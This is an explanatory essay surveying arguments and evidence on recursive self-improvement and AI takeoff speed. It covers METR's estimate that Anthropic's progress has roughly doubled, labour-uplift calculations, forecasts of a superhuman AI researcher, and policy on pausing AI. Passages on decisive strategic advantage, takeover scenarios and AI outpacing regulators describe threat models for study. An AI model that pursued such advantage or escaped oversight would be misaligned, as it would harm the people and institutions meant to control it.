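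Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power was getting much cheaper relative to researchers. The companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, which gives a σ of 2.58. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading models, which grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

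The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that computing power for research was always a third of computing power for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant for a decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

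Small experiments may also miss the ideas that matter most. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss breakthroughs that pay off only at large scale, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this, in which

capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*,

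where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

The ceiling on research effort may still be high, though. With σ at 0.8, research effort could rise as much as 16-fold, enough to fit several years of recent progress into each year. The shortage of chips is therefore a good argument against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a burst that lasts a year or two.

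### Ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the growth that Bostrom and others expect afterwards, and thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than they have given.

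Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s the United States approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and only an enormous increase in spending kept Moore's law going. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

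But the chip figures also show why progress could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5, so progress would have sped up if better chips had been able to do the research themselves.

Thorstad's better argument is that the returns would have to stay high for a long time. A few good years of data can't show that they will, and neither could the early history of computing. Ord's mathematics leads to a similar warning. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction. But whether gains look linear depends on the units. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the stronger player's expected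 odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

### How strong the loop is now

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates from the best current data that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be "roughly 5–10×" stronger just to sustain itself. He uses a model that Cunningham and colleagues published the same month, and their own rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from.

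Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point lets AI add at least 15% to research effort.

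Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI had contributed nothing then and the fourfold gain applied to all research, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

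Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only how much AI speeds up the work of human researchers, and research needs chips as well as labour. If labour counts for half of research effort and the inputs multiply, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, and the loop would have to be about 3.6 times stronger. If labour counts for a third, roughly the share of model development costs that one estimate assigns to salaries, the loop would have to be about five times stronger. Five is the lower end of Naam's range, so his figure looks reasonable as an average over the past two years.

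An average may be a poor guide to the next two points, though. Early language models hardly helped researchers, and recent ones help a lot, so each new point probably adds more than the last. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them say in a note published through METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

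Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but this argument has held up less well. In November, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely, accept that progress has sped up. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), their main point is that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last. Companies can keep paying more as long as investors fund them, but investors could run out of money or patience before AI can sustain its own progress.

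### From narrow skills to whole jobs

Even if AI sped up its own improvement, it might improve only at tasks that resemble AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce most of the value in the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI might therefore advance extremely fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but remain mediocre at managing a hospital.

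Narrow progress could also run out. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model, the others eventually limit overall progress, and the acceleration is temporary. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly doubts the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

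Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he concedes a good deal to the sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader said they used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether he had a real job where he did the same. Patel answered that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can't edit his videos, even though it can solve a Millennium Prize problem.

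Patel thinks AI research is an exception because computers can check many of its results, and that progress in this one field will spread to the rest. Researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also worked for generating text and images. Reasoning models learned from school mathematics and simple programming problems before people found them useful elsewhere. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By the end of that year, he expects AI to be able to learn new jobs about as flexibly as people do.

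Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is deciding what to measure and gathering the data to improve it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggested giving an AI only texts written before 1700 and seeing how long it takes to work out general relativity.

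Patel conceded more on data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do that without expertise in any other field, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. Davidson also thinks a shortage of data wouldn't stop an explosion.

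Patel's reply works for data that anyone can collect from the internet and clean up, but less well for jobs whose important lessons nobody has written down and whose results take years to appear. A chief executive, for example, may wait five years to learn whether a merger was a good idea. Patel's answer depends on AI researchers discovering a way of learning that needs very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might find one, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. The most important disagreement between Patel and the sceptics is therefore probably over how likely that discovery is.

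### Factories, regulators and habits

The remaining arguments apply even if AI becomes superhuman at every kind of thinking. Suppose it makes nine-tenths of some process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest. The process then runs ten times faster, and further improvements in AI make no difference. Thorstad uses this arithmetic, which he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck could slow self-improvement. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the same idea to the economy, where automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them.

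A related problem is the Baumol effect. Factories now make televisions very cheaply, but a television can't replace a nurse. Health care and education have been hard to make more efficient, so their relative prices have risen and they take up more of people's income. The sectors that improve slowest therefore come to matter most for overall growth. Cowen emphasizes this effect and expects hospitals, universities and government offices to adopt AI slowly. He also points out that if AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, the speed of regulatory approval would matter more than the speed of discovery.

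These limits cap how much AI could raise output, but not how quickly. An economy that became ten times as productive over 40 years would grow by about 6% a year. If it took ten years, growth would be about 26% a year, and output would double in just over three years. So the Baumol effect can rule out a takeoff only if adoption is also slow.

The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, thinks physical work will keep takeoff slow. He believed in a sudden takeoff until he started making a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers sent the wrong parts, chips warped in the oven, and things failed at random after 20 minutes. He was responding to a scenario from Kokotajlo's group that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and he asks whether the group had considered barnacles. A chip takes three months to make, and a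 cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, which greater intelligence would not shorten.

Delays of weeks and months would rule out a takeoff that transformed the physical world in days, but not one that took several years, as in Cotra's slow version. Hotz himself thinks machines will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

Politics might cause longer delays than engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. These cancellations slow AI's own progress as well as its effects, because they leave fewer chips for research. Slow adoption, by contrast, mostly delays impact takeoff. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, technologik also separates impact takeoff from progress in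 the models themselves.

### Productivity and output in 2026

The economic evidence so far mostly matches what the sceptics expected. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion says that AGI is "certainly here" but that the world "remains much the same". Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That is less than 0.3% more output a year, which is lower than Cowen's half a percentage point.

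Programming is one of the things AI does best, but even there much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. These figures are roughly consistent with writing code being 36% of the work behind a release and everything else taking as long as before. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. That limit would rise if AI also took over testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

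Output figures also miss some of AI's benefits to people. Cunningham and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots. The answers suggest that users gain substantially more than AI companies collect in revenue. National accounts leave out most of that gain, though the omission seems unlikely to hide a transformation of the economy.

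Small effects on output are also a problem for people who expect a slow takeoff. Christiano's argument implies that AI should transform the economy before it becomes superhuman, which seems less likely the longer AI improves without doing so. They are much less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who expects growth to look ordinary until an AI suddenly takes over. Slow adoption would produce ordinary growth figures in 2026 whether the AI inside the laboratories was about to level off or improve very quickly.

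## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

People who expect a fast, slow or negligible takeoff disagree about how much AI already speeds up AI research, whether that speedup compounds, and whether it spreads to the rest of the world. Measurements from inside AI companies might provide evidence that favors one of these views over the others, which economic output does not yet do.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Little or no takeoff |
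|---|---|---|---|
| How much does AI speed up AI research now? | Perhaps very little, since the jump may come later | Noticeably, and by more each year | Modestly, because experiments and other work hold it back |
| Does the speedup compound? | Yes, through software alone | Yes, but over years, and perhaps only with new chips and factories | No, or only briefly |
| Does it reach the wider world? | Hardly at all until AI is far superhuman | Yes, before AI is superhuman | Slowly, over decades |

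A large speedup today would mainly be evidence against the view that there will be little or no takeoff. It would be weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, because both sides expect AI to help with research before it can take the research over. They disagree about how long that stage will last. Yudkowsky thought AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or an hour, so a year of partial help would be closer to what Christiano expected.

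### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for the work free of charge.

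METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The figure rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores would rise almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

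The interval covers only statistical error. When METR varied how it analysed the scores, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's record is the better guide.

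The estimate also depends on whether the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who track only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

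METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but was confident that training computation hadn't started growing faster. AI still couldn't contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" there.

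Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that the public has to trust METR on this.

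There are reasons to trust METR's word. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also criticised the redactions, although it noted that it might lose access to companies in future as a result. But its staff didn't have free use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

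Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The two versions are consistent, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative summary than "less than two".

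On this index, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but nobody has shown that a point at the top of the scale represents the same gain in useful ability as one lower down. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its models already get most of the answers right, so further improvement hardly shows in the scores.

### From a doubling to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research, and Cotra (2026) estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. The argument has four steps, and each depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

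| Quantity | How many times the old level | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of overall progress | 2 | METR's estimate is right, and AI caused most of the acceleration |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2–3 | Training computation kept growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at the start | 4–9 | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that computing power kept growing at its old rate |
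| Research labour, now | about 10 | Ideas get harder to find, hiring didn't speed up, and AI has been driving the faster pace for several months |

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so if overall progress doubles while computation grows at the same rate as before, algorithms must supply all of the increase. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, 5 from algorithms and 5 from computation. To reach 20 while computation still supplies 5, algorithms have to supply 15, three times as many as before. If they used to supply two-thirds of the total, they have to advance 2.5 times as fast. In general, if algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, they must now advance 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. Cotra's best guess is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

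The next step, from algorithms to labour, must account for the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by experimental computing power, and chips stay on their old trend, doubling the effort takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. This gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

METR's evidence about training computation doesn't show that computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks faster growth in this computing power is a likely cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much as the old trend implied, tripling research effort would take 4.5 times the labour instead of 9. Knowing how Anthropic's experimental computing power had grown could therefore improve the estimate a good deal.

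Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort. That effort grows quickly if research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. Two months at 2.5 times the old pace would put algorithms three months ahead of the old trend, where each further improvement takes about 1.3 times as much effort. The labour needed to keep up that pace would then rise from about 6 times the old level to about 11, and after four months it would be about 19.

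The figure of 10 therefore depends heavily on when AI began to drive the acceleration, which METR's public findings don't establish. It depends just as much on the size of the acceleration. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the extra progress, the same reasoning gives a starting labour uplift of only 2 to 3. Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower than 10, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

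A tenfold labour uplift is more valuable than ten times as many employees, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares the uplift to a time warp in which every researcher does ten days of work for each day that passes outside. By the same reasoning, hiring alone could probably never have produced such an uplift.

### Checking the labour figure

An estimate based on how much code Anthropic's staff write is much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain in *When AI builds itself*.

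Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure means for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the contributions of coding and other work multiply. Eight times as much code then gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Cotra's figure of 10 would require AI to speed up everything else researchers do about 12-fold, unless researchers now write much more code than they did in the spring.

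The estimate of 2.8 hardly changes if other work limits the usefulness of code more than this. Suppose researchers had to increase their other work in proportion to their code. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their other work, by spending all their time on it, so they could use only twice as much code. The actual researchers wrote eight times as much, which suggests that the extra code was worth having. Across a wide range of assumptions, Kwa gets an uplift between about 2.6 and 3.1.

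This reasoning fails if people write code for bad reasons. AI-written code may be wordier, and in a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Writing code with AI is also fun, and people now produce things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Allowing for all this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree.

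Kwa and Cotra also mean slightly different things by a doubling. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for 55% of research effort and computing power for 45%. Under this formula, a labour uplift of about 3.5 doubles the pace of research, and an uplift of 2.8 multiplies it by 1.8. Cotra's figure is higher partly because some overall progress comes from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up, so the pace of research has to more than double for overall progress to double.

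Kwa's estimate dates from July, before the newest internal models, and the amount of code was rising fast. It was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The square-root rule converts these figures to labour uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Uplift could have been well above 3 by October, but reaching 10 would have taken a much faster rise than the code figures show. An uplift of several times seems fairly secure, but the claim of a tenfold uplift depends on redacted evidence or staff self-reports.

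Staff reports are a weak guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

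Trials have started to err in the other direction, by understating how much AI speeds up work. They require developers to do some tasks without AI, which many no longer want to do. METR (2026) found that 30–50% of the developers it surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR treats its measured speedup as a likely lower bound.

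### Does the speedup compound?

A one-time doubling of research speed, even if it lasts, is not an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop that could drive such an explosion into three parts and considers how METR's findings bear on each.

1. **Better AI adds research labour.** This is much stronger than he had thought. Two years' worth of progress on the index gave Anthropic far more extra labour than he would have expected.
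2. **Extra labour adds research effort.** This is slightly stronger. Progress sped up although training computation didn't grow faster, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck, where extra labour hardly helps at all. But chips could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
3. **Extra effort improves AI.** This is a bit stronger. Some of the early acceleration came from factors other than AI, so progress may simply have been easier than it looked.

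If AI is not behind the faster progress, and neither hiring nor experimental computing power sped up, the remaining explanation is that research effort produces more progress than expected, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson therefore updates strongly towards AI research being automated soon and moderately towards an explosion afterwards, though he says it "could still go either way".

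The labour uplift can also be used to check Naam's claim that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By the calculation in the previous section, each point on the capabilities index has to raise research effort by 15%. If labour and chips count equally, Kwa's 2.5-fold labour uplift raises effort about 1.6-fold. That is about 3% for each of the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so the loop would have to be five times stronger, as Naam thought. Cotra's tenfold uplift would raise effort by about 7.5% a point, which is half of what the loop needs.

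These are averages, and the latest points may have added more than the average. If the uplift went from 4 to 10 over the last four points, effort would have risen by about 12% a point, close to the threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the recent rise was that steep, though its steepness matters more to the question of compounding than the headline figure of 1.9 does.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

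METR's assessment surprised people who had already expected rapid progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks people shouldn't have been surprised, because Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before. As recently as August 2025, METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that AI might match people at difficult, months-long research projects "in under a decade".

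The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of the assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its own model that gave a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the boldest. METR's figures give about the same speedup as the update if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

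All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods.

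| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgement about what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
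| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Some start from METR's estimate and others from what Anthropic reports about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. For example, if the true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, the full model would keep a less dramatic set of runs.

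Keeping only the runs that match the new figure has another problem. The model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, so it may well be wrong about how AI progress works. The matching runs are ones in which AI was already very good at research and was improving quickly. If the speedup came from something the model leaves out, those runs may not be a good guide to 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They tried to find out why the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

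## How takeoff speed bears on slowing AI down

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Most people in this debate want more time at some point before superintelligence, but they disagree about when to take it, who should take it and what the downsides would be. Takeoff speed affects all three questions, partly because it determines how much a lead over rivals is worth.

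### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is one big enough for the leader to impose its will on everyone else. Whether a lead in AI would become one depends on how much other technology, especially weapons, the leader could develop before its rivals caught up. Multiplying the length of the lead by Cotra's measure of takeoff, the years of physical progress per calendar year, gives a rough estimate. The table uses speeds from the two invented histories described earlier.

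| Years of physical progress per calendar year | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no takeoff) | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 (first history, 2030) | 9 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| 15 (first history, 2032) | about 4 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 300 (second history, 2030) | 75 years | 150 years | 300 years |

A technological lead of a few years probably isn't enough to dominate the world. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and it still couldn't dictate to other countries. A lead of 150 years would be like a modern army fighting one from the 1870s. If a fast takeoff fit that much progress into six months, a rival following exactly the same path six months behind might have no defence.

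The table counts a design as a finished weapon, but the leader would still have to build it, which gives rivals time. A rival with nuclear weapons might deter even a leader seven years ahead. The leader's advantage is therefore clear only at the fastest takeoff speeds.

A lead also gives the leader time to work on safety without falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese developers by more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates the American lead over China at 4–8 months. The group thinks China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models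 and algorithms.

In a fast takeoff, an extra month of safety work is more valuable, but so is the month of lead that the leading developer gives up to do it. If a rival can steal the model, a lead is worth nothing, whether the developer wants to use it for safety work or to stay ahead.

### Whether delay makes the jump larger

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a LessWrong post from the same year, gives the best case its two authors could make for this view, which neither of them fully accepts. The case has four premises:

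1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one. Researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, and governments have time to respond.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI arrives soon.
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments usually regulate in response to events.
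4. People can get through this kind of takeoff safely, for example because companies would agree to slow down once tests revealed dangerous abilities.

The authors agree that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, so the case for hurrying rests on the second premise. They give two main reasons for it. The leading companies were few, Western and fairly cautious at the time, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. There were also few unused chips, and a delay might let more pile up, creating what is known as a compute overhang.

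If a government bans larger training runs for two years but companies keep buying chips, the first run after the ban can use two years' worth of extra chips at once. Davidson's figures for the past decade suggest how big the jump might be, with more spending and cheaper computation together adding about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to the largest runs and better algorithms adding 0.4.

| What continues during a two-year ban | Increase in effective compute at the first run afterwards |
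|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 100-fold |
| Chips only | 16-fold |
| Algorithms only | 6-fold |
| Neither | None |

In Davidson's aggressive case, AI needs only ten times as much effective compute to go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. If the ban began when AI could perform a fifth, a 16-fold jump in compute would close the gap in one training run. In his median case, the same jump would close about a third of it. Accumulated chips are therefore most dangerous if takeoff would have been fast anyway. They also let a company run more AI researchers, which would speed up a software intelligence explosion.

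The simplest reply is to limit chips too. One commenter thinks this would be easier than limiting software, because chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain that spans several countries. A government could also lift the ban in stages, so companies wouldn't use all the extra chips at once.

Another commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the later, more dangerous stage by about three months, since chips would keep improving during the pause but algorithms would not. If so, a pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. A third commenter thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months now, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30.

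The most basic objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. One reader accepted this but still favoured hurrying. They thought hurrying would cut the chance of survival from 1% to 0% if a fast takeoff was possible and alignment was hard, but raise it from 5% to 50% if spare chips and money mattered a lot and alignment was merely tricky. If the two cases are given equal weight, the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without, but nearly all of the difference comes from the guess of 50%.

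The argument about coordination has weakened since 2023, because Chinese companies are now less than a year behind. Chips could also accumulate faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If the chips were still delivered during a long pause, the company would have a huge stock of them when the pause ended.

### Saving the delay for takeoff

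If time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, people could let AI develop at full speed now and slow it down later. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI. It thinks a constant limit would be better than none, but that most of the extra time would come while AI was still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and the AIs are clever enough to help with alignment and government.

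People who save delay for takeoff may never get to use it. Suppose a month of delay during takeoff is worth five months of delay now. Saving that month is then better only if the chance of getting to use it is above one in five. A government might change its mind, or a rival might by then be too close to allow a delay. People might also take so long to agree that takeoff has started that AI passes a more dangerous milestone first.

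A faster takeoff makes slowing AI down late in its development more valuable, but makes the chance to do so easier to miss. In the second invented history, AI goes from doing 20% of a company's research tasks in January to all of them by April. A regulator who needed three months to confirm that something had changed would act after AI had taken over the research.

Some rules slow AI more when takeoff is faster, without anyone having to predict its speed. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule barely slows research if AI hardly helps with it or improves slowly, but slows it a lot if AI is improving very quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the best one. People who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion might accept the rule, since they should expect it to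 make little difference.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anyone who plans to slow AI down during takeoff needs a way to tell that takeoff has begun. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways.

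Anthropic's first criterion is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI to improve as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

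On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed.

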